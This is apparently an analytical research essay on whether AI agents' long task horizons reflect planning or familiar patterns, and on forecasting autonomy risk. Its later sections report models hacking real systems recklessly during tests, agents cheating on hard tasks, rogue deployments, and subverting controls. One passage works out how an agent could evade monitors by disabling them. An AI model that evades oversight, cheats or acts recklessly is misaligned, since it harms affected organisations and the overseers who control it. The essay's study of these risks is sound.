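A model cannot have stored the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. New results in mathematics and computer science therefore rule out pure recall more firmly than renamed puzzles or private games do, provided the problem was open, which isn't always clear. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and from 2024 to August 2025 the status of 111 of them changed from open to solved. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), some of these had been solved years earlier. A model could appear to solve such a problem by recalling the earlier solution.

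Forgotten papers can't explain the most prominent results of 2026. One concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem in which a formula contains many constraints, each involving at most three true-or-false variables. The task is to decide whether any assignment of values satisfies every constraint. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* assignments, so trying them all soon becomes impossible as *n* grows. Most researchers accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that no method can avoid exponential growth in running time in the worst case, and they based many other results on it.

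In October 2026, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refutes the exponential time hypothesis. The "o(n)" means the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. The model had no known answer to recall, and most of its training text on the subject assumed that no such algorithm existed. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis and produced a proof that a computer could check line by line.

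A model that knows thousands of proof techniques may solve an open problem by combining two that had never been used together. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs of the 3-SAT result within days, so once people knew that the hypothesis was false, they could apparently prove it with methods they already understood. But human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from known techniques, and choosing and combining the right ones over many dependent steps can require a lot of planning.

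Extensive search with automatic checking is another possible explanation. If each independent attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof, 5,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, and a proof checker can discard the failures. Someone who saw only the finished proof might greatly overestimate how well the system had planned each attempt. But search cannot be the whole explanation. A long proof involves so many choices that random attempts would almost never succeed, so the system must already be good at picking promising steps.

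It would therefore help to know how often these systems fail. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems. Nobody had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. People then wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model translated them into a form that a proof checker could verify. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, took the $2,000 to be the cost of each problem and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that the model had failed on some others, and guessed that its success rate was at most 1 to 5%.

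Lists of problems chosen in advance avoid this difficulty, because everyone can see what remains unsolved. Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard in June 2026 to grade AI answers to ten problems for the First Proof project. Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that seven of the ten received a passing grade across four AI systems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a fixed set of open problems that mathematicians have ranked by importance. According to Understanding AI, AI had solved three of the 50 by August, mostly less interesting ones. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests counting solutions to older lists, such as Hilbert's problems, though it calls this a crude measure.

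By December the pace was much faster. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, 2026) ranked open problems by how many papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. During a wave of AI results, 32 were resolved in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a year. Ranking by mentions doesn't favour problems that suit AI, so a few lucky successes could not produce this result.

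Finding a counterexample can be mostly a matter of trying many candidates, so djbinder also checked whether AI depends on counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, they made up about a fifth of AI results, slightly less than their share of human results over the past decade. The count does not measure how many attempts each solution took, so the systems may still rely heavily on search.

### What stays familiar

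These tests differ in what they take away, and something familiar is left in each of them:

| Setting | What is unfamiliar | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed planning puzzles | Names | Structure of the puzzle, standard methods |
| Random chess positions | Arrangement of the pieces | Rules and goal |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Rules and goal | Grid format, basic ideas such as objects and gravity |
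| Open problems | The answer | Definitions, proof techniques |

Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched a leading planning program on renamed puzzles but scored 0.4% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, although both settings were unfamiliar. It could evidently plan when it had all the rules in writing. In the games, it also had to discover the rules and remember what it had learnt, and either requirement could have caused its low score.

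GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people often finish in about eight minutes. The test's poor memory settings partly explain the low score. Even with better settings, the model's score on the public games was below OpenAI's estimate for the average person. Solving an open problem in a well-studied field apparently takes different skills from learning the rules of an unfamiliar game.

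Claude Opus 4.6's results are the most directly relevant to METR's metric because the model has a 12-hour horizon. In March 2026, it scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 and made illegal moves in most of the random chess positions. The memory settings and minimal reasoning put it at a disadvantage, but a long horizon on software tasks didn't guarantee competence in unfamiliar settings. By November, leading models had mastered the same games. Nobody has published results for these models on the random chess positions, which would help show whether the improvement extends beyond games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

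None of this evidence provides a familiarity ratio for long tasks. Human results are available for the games, but people take minutes rather than days to play them. Open problems can occupy people for decades, but they have no human completion time because nobody has solved them. In all four settings, a computer can also check the result, whether it is a plan, a chess move, a finished level or a proof.

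## Performance where feedback is slow or unclear

Much human work has no automatic check. A programmer can learn within minutes whether a test passes, but a scientist who chooses a research direction may wait months to see how it turns out, and may never know whether another would have been better. Kahneman and Klein trusted human intuition only where people could practise with quick, clear feedback, and AI models depend on feedback in a similar way.

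Much of models' skill in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and the model learns from the successful ones. If an attempt and its check take ten minutes, one computer can produce 144 scored attempts a day, whereas a six-month research project produces two results a year. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

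When feedback is unclear, developers need more of it. If a judge picks the better of two research plans only 60% of the time, a developer would need about 65 independent judgments for the majority to be right 95% of the time, whereas a reliable test can show in one run whether a program works. If the judges share a bias, extra judgments don't remove it, and a model trained on them learns it.

If agents owe their long horizons mostly to patterns they learnt through this kind of training, they should do much worse at work that is hard to check. A general ability to plan should carry over better. But a drop in performance wouldn't settle the matter, because agents may also lack information that people in the job have.

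### METR's judgment tasks

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing an evaluation is hard because the designer has to foresee how models will behave, including how they might pass without having the ability being tested. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

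Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It also reports that METR now rates newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if the rating describes a design's quality and "useful" means that METR would adopt it. Faisal sums up the update as showing that no model cleared the bar, which is hard to reconcile with the rating that Faisal also reports.

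Models got better at these designs over the year even though no program can score them, so progress is not confined to work that a program can check. The rate of improvement is hard to measure because a move from one verbal grade to another can't be converted into a doubling time, and METR has only a few such tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

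In June, METR (2026) concluded that agents were significantly weaker at challenges that require strategic judgment, stealth or a good model of an adversary. It based this partly on eight open-ended tasks, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The same agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. These tasks require an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code, but the agent knows exactly what the finished program must do.

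### Costly tasks and messy tasks

A suite with hundreds of tasks must use mostly tasks that are cheap to build and run, and these may be unusually easy for AI. Kinniment and colleagues therefore also looked at more expensive tasks. Agents succeeded somewhat less often on these than on other tasks of the same length, but agents' time horizons on them doubled at a similar rate.

Kwa and colleagues had found much the same when they compared tidy tasks with messy ones. They scored tasks on 16 features common in real work, such as a changing environment, irreversible mistakes, and no clear way to check progress. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than their length would predict, but the trend over time was about as steep as on the tidier ones.

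In both comparisons, agents do worse on the more realistic tasks, but the gap does not widen. Neither comparison covers much of ordinary work, however. Even the messiest tasks that Kwa and colleagues scored had no more than half of the 16 features, and most had far fewer. The gap could still grow on projects with most of those features.

### Code that passes its tests

Automatic scoring can also miss part of a job that looks easy to check. In August 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the agent's solutions, 38% passed automatic tests that the projects' developers had written. A person then read the code and judged that none of the solutions was ready to merge into the project.

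The code that passed often worked, but it lacked its own tests or documentation, or fell short of the project's standards in other ways. METR estimated that a developer would need about 26 minutes to fix a typical submission, roughly a third of the time needed for the whole task. The agent had therefore saved some work despite its holistic score of zero.

A larger comparison in March 2026 found a smaller gap. METR asked maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half, after adjusting for the fact that they also reject some fixes written by people. The agents, built on models from 2024 and 2025, got only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a review.

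Few of these shortcomings look like failures to plan. Most models can write documentation when asked. An agent may leave it out because nobody told it what the project expects, or because its training rewarded only passing tests.

### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies now also publish data on how agents perform on employees' real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates how often agents complete researchers' tasks unaided. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, adds that some researchers' coding agents use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

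METR's formula gives a rough estimate of the horizons behind these success rates. If the typical task in this group takes a person 2 hours 50 minutes and the curve has a steepness of 0.86, the 50% horizon was about 42 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That is a doubling every four months, close to METR's own figure of 3.6. Steepness values between 0.6 and 1.2 give doubling times from just under three months to five and a half. So agents seem to be improving at OpenAI's research work about as fast as on METR's tasks, but from a much lower level. The October horizon is about a seventeenth of the working week that GPT-6 Astra reportedly manages in METR's suite.

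OpenAI explained its methods in September, in an earlier instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figures were produced the same way, they cover the part of research where feedback is clearest, and agents may do worse on the rest.

In the September data, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI said it now had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its definition of an intern allows for human direction, so the claim is consistent with the lower success rates for unaided work.

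Google's report on its latest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), similarly finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI is automating some parts of it with people still involved. The author and investor Ramez Naam used Google's published data on the model's performance on internal company tasks to calculate that Google's agents have an 80% horizon of about nine minutes.

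### Naam's comparison with benchmark forecasts

Naam argues that the best-known charts of AI progress greatly overstate what agents can do at work. As evidence, Naam compares the 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with two kinds of forecast. One takes a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and converts it into a METR horizon. The other is the original *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years.

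| At 80% success | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon on internal tasks | 16 min | 9 min |
| Converted from the same model's benchmark scores | 33 times as long (about 9 h) | 41 times as long (about 6 h) |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times as long (about 30 h) | 114 times as long (about 17 h) |

Naam finds an even larger gap, 133 times for OpenAI and 177 times for Google, by converting the benchmark scores of the best model available on September 1 into an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which nobody has measured. If METR's curve has a steepness of 0.86, that 80% horizon would imply a 50% horizon of more than three working weeks.

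METR's measurements suggest a shorter 80% horizon. With the same steepness, an agent with a 50% horizon of a week has an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, which supports the 9 hours that Naam uses for OpenAI's model. But Claude Opus 4.6 had a much flatter curve, with an 80% horizon less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. For an agent like that, a 50% horizon of a week would mean an 80% horizon of three to four hours, and Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink to about 14-fold.

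The horizons measured on internal tasks may also be too short, because some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to make a flawed idea work, or to use data it has no permission to open. Naam lists this among critics' objections, and it affects the horizon at 80% success much more than the horizon at 50%.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 3 hours on possible tasks and a steepness of 0.86, which puts its 80% horizon at 36 minutes. Now suppose 15% of the tasks it is given are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it has to complete 94% of the possible ones, which it can do only if they take a person 7 minutes or less. The impossible tasks therefore cut its 80% horizon by a factor of five, but its 50% horizon only from 3 hours to 2.

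Minutes are also a poor unit for horizons this short, because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's suite. If that holds for research work too, an agent that is only slightly better could have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes instead of 16, and Naam's ratio for OpenAI would drop from 33 to about 18.

The two sides of the comparison may measure human time differently. OpenAI estimates how long a person would take, and may have in mind one of its own researchers rather than an outsider. METR's contractors needed 64 to 93 extra minutes. Adding that time to OpenAI's 50% horizon would raise it to between three and a half and four hours, and a working week would then be 10 to 12 times as long as the horizon, down from about 17 times. ErnestScribbler allows a factor of 2.3 for systematic errors in METR's human times, which is too small to close the remaining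 gap.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon inside OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. According to Faisal, the gap roughly tripled. But METR's central trend doubles every 3.6 months, so it grows only 2.2 times in four months. Even if agents had made no progress on real work, their gap with that trend would have grown only by that factor, so a tripling depends on forecasts that rise faster than the trend.

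Success rates can also understate progress when researchers start delegating harder tasks. If an agent completes 60% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, and four fifths of its tasks are routine, it succeeds 52% of the time. Suppose its successor completes 70% and 30%, and researchers trust it enough to make half of its tasks difficult. It would succeed only 50% of the time, despite being better at both kinds of task. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by length corrects for the change in length, but not for tasks that are harder in other ways.

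People also tend not to give agents work they expect them to fail at, which makes agents look better than they would across all research. Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do on real work without help, but a gap of 10 to 20 times is much easier to defend than one of more than 100.

### Planning, context or training

Agents could fall short at real work because they plan badly, lack context, or had too little feedback on such work in training. Missing context has the most direct support. Understanding AI points out that most benchmark tasks are self-contained, unlike many tasks people do at work. A colleague who has spent a year on a project knows which shortcuts are acceptable and what the team tried last month, and may never write this knowledge down. Agents lack it, much as METR's contractors did.

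Missing context is less of an obstacle when an agent can look it up. OpenAI's staff say that agents excel at fixing problems with the company's internal research systems, which no outsider would know. Several teams have held office hours for researchers who needed help with their experiments, but attendance has fallen this year and one team has stopped holding them. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that agents can handle unfamiliar systems when logs and documents describe them.

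Missing context also can't easily explain why models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, because most of what a reader needs is in the argument itself. Weak planning is an unlikely cause too, since scoring an argument doesn't require a long series of dependent actions. Limited training feedback is a better explanation. Philosophers often disagree about how good an argument is, so a developer can't write a program that scores models' verdicts as reliably as it could score their answers to a maths problem.

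OpenAI's results fit this explanation only in part. Agents that monitor a training run constantly get new measurements, and many faults probably look like earlier ones, so recognition should work well there. But agents did worst on the code that serves models, which developers can also test by checking its output and measuring its speed. Perhaps the tests need too much expensive hardware for agents to practice often, or the code depends on details of OpenAI's systems that agents don't know.

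Weak planning is the hardest of the three to assess. The MirrorCode results show that agents can stay coherent through work that would take a person weeks when the goal is precise. But a precise goal removes much of the need to plan, because nobody has to decide what to build. OpenAI's data add little, since high-level planning is only a tiny share of the work its researchers give agents. The interventions on longer tasks are also ambiguous, because a person who steps in may be correcting a bad plan or supplying a fact the agent had no way to know.

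Planning also depends on judging which expected outcome is best. A chess program that searches deeply but misjudges the positions it reaches will still choose bad moves. Likewise, a research agent could correctly predict where each of three projects would lead and then pick the least valuable one. The agent would fail because it had too little feedback on what makes research valuable, and looking further ahead would not help.

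A tester could separate the three causes by giving agents the same research problem in several forms. If an agent does much better once it has the team's notes and past discussions, it lacked context. If it still does badly, the tester could describe the likely results of several plans and ask the agent to rank them. An agent that ranks them as experienced researchers do, but can't produce a good plan itself, probably has trouble planning. One that can't rank them lacks judgment.

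## What this means for forecasts of autonomy risk

Autonomy risk is the risk that an AI system causes serious harm by acting over time without human direction. Forecasters often estimate when this risk will become severe by extending the trend in time horizons to some threshold, such as a month of human work. Different kinds of harm require different abilities, so if long horizons come mostly from recognizing familiar patterns and executing steps reliably, this method could give dates that are years too early for some harms and roughly right for others.

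### What each kind of harm requires

An agent can cause some harm, such as computer intrusion, using only well-known methods. Security researchers have published many intrusion techniques, models can practise them in training, and an intruder usually finds out at once whether an attempt worked. An agent that reliably applies templates can do much of this work, especially if each attempt takes few resources and it can make many.

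In 2026, models from several AI companies entered the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between late July and early September. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. METR has investigated how agents behaved in another hacking incident, involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

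In Anthropic's incidents, the models were working on tasks that testers had set, not on long-term plans of their own. An agent that relied entirely on templates could have done the same. Such an agent might even be more dangerous, because if it follows a familiar routine without checking whether the routine still fits, it may not notice that its target is real. The danger depends largely on what an agent can reach and how closely people supervise it, so it makes little sense to wait for proof of long-range planning before taking precautions.

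Agents can speed up AI research long before they can automate it, which requires more than known methods. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from METR's interviews at Anthropic. Researchers there once left some ideas untested because writing the code for each could take up to two days, and with AI help they now try far more of them. Templates and reliable execution help a lot with coding an experiment that someone else has chosen, but they probably aren't enough for choosing experiments, where feedback is slow and models are still weak. Even if people keep choosing the experiments, faster research adds to autonomy risk because it leaves them less time to test each model before a stronger one arrives.

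Templates are least useful to an agent that has to keep operating for weeks while people try to stop it. A defender can deliberately make the usual method fail by changing the circumstances, as the tester did with the online shop's small disk. The defender can close an account, move the data or set a trap, then try something else once the agent adapts. An agent with a very large stock of templates might get by for a while, but to last it would probably have to predict what the defender will do and revise its plans when the prediction is wrong. METR's tasks seldom involve other people, let alone opponents, so the time horizon is a poor guide to this ability.

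### How risk assessments use horizons

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers this last kind of risk in a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The report is about rogue deployments, in which a set of agents runs autonomously without people knowing. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

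The horizon was only part of the evidence. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, lists a horizon of more than two days, meaning working days, along with several other results:

- METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misaligned behaviour.
- Cheating was involved in 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks.
- Monitoring systems caught over 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios.
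- Agents scored about 72% on a test of subverting such controls, compared with about 90% for human experts.

A task-length horizon gives some evidence about whether an agent has the means to do harm. METR needed other evidence to assess whether the agent would try and whether anyone would notice, because the horizon measures neither.

The monitoring figure also helps explain why starting a rogue deployment is so much easier than maintaining one. If monitors catch 80% of an agent's forbidden actions, each independently of the others, the agent has a one in five chance of getting away with a single action but only about a one in 3,000 chance of getting away with five in a row. Its odds of getting away with all five would be much better if the first success let it disable the monitor or move to an unmonitored computer.

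In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the argument relied on internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how staff used the model.

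METR (2026) reviewed this argument and found it inadequate. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating any of it. METR still agreed with the conclusion because evidence since the model's release supported it, including METR's own evaluation results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, so METR evidently did not treat a horizon of that length as a sign of high risk.

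Anthropic reported results for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, on tasks that would take a person over 40 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's launch, notes that the model completed two of three such AI research tasks. Three tasks are too few to establish a horizon, because an agent with only a 20% chance at each would pass at least two about one time in ten. The same analysis converted the model's score on a combined benchmark index into a horizon of 87 hours, but the upper end of METR's confidence interval for an early version was only 55 hours.

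By August, the question had become how much AI was already accelerating Anthropic's research. Brinsa reports that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. In a private version of its risk report, Anthropic put its central estimate slightly under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

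### From a horizon to a date

A forecast based on horizons needs a starting point, a growth rate and a threshold. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, and its horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as in Kinniment and colleagues' central estimate. A forecaster decides that some risk becomes serious at 200 hours, or five working weeks. Let *H* be the current horizon, *H\** the threshold and *D* the doubling time. If the risk depends on unfamiliar tasks, the forecaster also needs the familiarity ratio *R*, which testers can estimate by timing people and agents on matched familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The agent's horizon on unfamiliar tasks is *H/R*, so it reaches the threshold after

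$$T = D \log_2\!\left(\frac{R\,H^*}{H}\right)$$

If familiarity makes no difference, the familiarity ratio *R* is 1, and the horizon has to grow fivefold. That takes 2.3 doublings, or about 8 months. If *R* is 10, the agent starts from a 4-hour horizon on unfamiliar tasks and needs 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months, so the forecast date is a year later. If its horizon on unfamiliar tasks also grows at half the rate, doubling every 7.2 months, the total is about 41 months.

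| Familiarity ratio | Months to 200 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Months to 200 hours, doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 17 |
| 3 | 14 | 28 |
| 10 | 20 | 41 |
| 30 | 26 | 52 |

A fixed gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks therefore pushes the forecast date back only modestly. At this growth rate, a tenfold gap adds 12 months whether the threshold is 200 hours or 2,000. Slower growth has a much larger effect because it lengthens the whole wait, so it adds more time the further away the threshold is.

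However, if horizons grow more slowly on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, the familiarity ratio can't stay at 10. In the 41-month case, it would rise to about 32 after a year. When the agent could do 200 hours of unfamiliar work, its horizon on familiar tasks would be about 100,000 hours, or fifty years of full-time work, and the ratio would be 500. A gap that large would be hard to miss, but the change after one year might go unnoticed. An estimate from only 40 altered tasks, for example, would be too rough to show that the ratio had tripled.

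The available evidence favours a fairly stable gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Time horizons have grown at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks and across several domains, and agents' success on OpenAI's internal research tasks has risen about as fast as METR's trend. But none of these comparisons measured familiarity, and developers may have trained models heavily in all of these areas.

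The choice of threshold is also uncertain. In its January note, METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone on a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the person's whole job alone. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so its data can't distinguish between the two. METR also points out that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, although an agent that can try a harmful action repeatedly may not need to be reliable.

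### Faster progress at Anthropic

A constant doubling time assumes that AI doesn't change the speed of its own development. METR tested this assumption at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff.

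METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

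When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. People outside the company therefore have to rely on METR's judgment for much of the case.

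The estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it is no better evidence of planning than the horizon is. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to messy tasks that are hard to define. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". So development seems to have sped up considerably while people still directed the main work.

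Doubling the overall rate of progress takes much more than a doubling of researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. Models improve both because companies use more computing power and because researchers find more efficient methods. If growth in computing power stays the same, the methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour *L* and computing power for experiments *C* matter equally, the rate of improvement in methods is proportional to

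$$\sqrt{L \times C}$$

If *C* stays on its old path, *L* has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much *L*. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, and Cotra's rough estimate of the effective increase in labour is now about tenfold.

In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had doubted even a fourfold speed-up when Anthropic suggested one earlier in the year. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if half of a researcher's work is something other than coding, and the two can't substitute for each other, even instantaneous coding can at most double the researcher's output. Under that assumption, a tenfold increase would require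 AI to help with nearly everything researchers do, including deciding what to try.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thought METR's findings already met this standard. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

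### Why forecasters disagree

METR's findings led several forecasters to expect much faster progress. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, models when AI will take over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimates to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave a less than 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

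Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Several of their simpler extrapolations, using measures such as staff-reported speed-ups and the share of tasks that AI leads at Anthropic, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

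None of these simpler methods directly extrapolates METR's time horizon, although the group had relied heavily on it earlier in the year. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) describe in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* how their forecasts changed in the spring. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the 80% horizon that such an AI would need from three years to one.

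By a rough calculation, Kokotajlo's change to the doubling time matters more than the change to the required horizon. If the 80% horizon starts at one hour and a year has 2,000 working hours, the horizon reaches three years in 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves another 6 months. The group's actual model is more complicated because it also lets the doubling time change as horizons grow.

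METR's January note reports that one setting, for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before, can move the model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2050. There is a good argument for some acceleration, since an AI that could do anything a person can would have no upper limit on its horizon, and growth at a constant doubling time would never reach that point. But forecasters have little data on when growth would speed up or by how much.

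The following example starts from a 40-hour horizon and a first doubling that takes 3.6 months.

| Each later doubling takes | Months to 320 hours | Months to about 41,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 10 | 23 |
| The same time | 11 | 36 |
| 10% more time than the one before | 12 | 57 |

The three assumptions give almost the same forecasts for the first year, but the dates they give for reaching a horizon of 41,000 hours, or about twenty years of work, are almost three years apart. In the accelerating case, the horizon would become infinite after exactly 36 months, which shows how much a small assumption can affect a long-range forecast.

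Other forecasters have expected progress to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes much of the recent speed to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which companies could expand quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but not once it used a large share. The author's best guess was that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months does not yet show this slowdown. The author also thought AI might double companies' research speed once models had horizons of about six months. METR reported roughly that speed-up at Anthropic when the best public models had horizons of about a week, although Anthropic's unreleased models may have had longer ones.

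Models would face a more lasting obstacle if they needed new training data in every field, which is likely if they are strong mainly in crystallised ability. Horizons could then keep doubling on METR's chart while agents improved slowly at tasks such as negotiating with hostile people or running an organisation in a crisis. In that case, the familiarity ratio would keep growing, and the 41-month forecast would be closer to the truth than the 20-month one.

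The usual reply is that automated research could remove the limit. AI systems could build training tasks for neglected fields much faster than people do, or find methods that let models learn from far fewer examples. If they succeeded, slow progress in a field today would be little evidence about its progress in two years. A forecaster who accepts this should watch AI research most closely, since a breakthrough there could speed up progress in every other field.

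The reply is plausible, but it assumes that more research labour is enough. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that forecasters often treat as one. The first is that AI will soon automate AI research, which Davidson considers much more likely after METR's findings. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, and Davidson's view on this changed only moderately. For this acceleration to continue, better AI has to add research labour, the labour has to increase total research effort even if computing power doesn't grow any faster, and the extra effort has to improve AI enough to keep the cycle going.

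METR's findings are good evidence that better AI adds labour. They also suggest that extra labour can have some effect despite a shortage of computing power, because progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. That shortage could still become serious later. A shortage of data could too, since even a million automated researchers can't get the result of a six-month trial in a week, though they might need fewer trials or learn to simulate them well enough.

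Agents could carry out intrusions and speed up AI research before they can plan in unfamiliar settings. Someone who thinks that long horizons reflect recognition can easily overlook this and be falsely reassured. Even well-informed forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Cotra's January forecast for horizons looked far too low by March. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

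People who treat a long horizon as evidence of general planning are more likely to forecast autonomy risks too early, especially the risk from agents that could survive for months against determined opponents. Agents may reach a 200-hour horizon on software tasks by the end of next summer and still lack that ability. A forecast that is too early might lead a company to put its limited safety effort into the wrong threat, and if the date passes without incident, people may stop believing correct warnings about intrusions or accelerating research.
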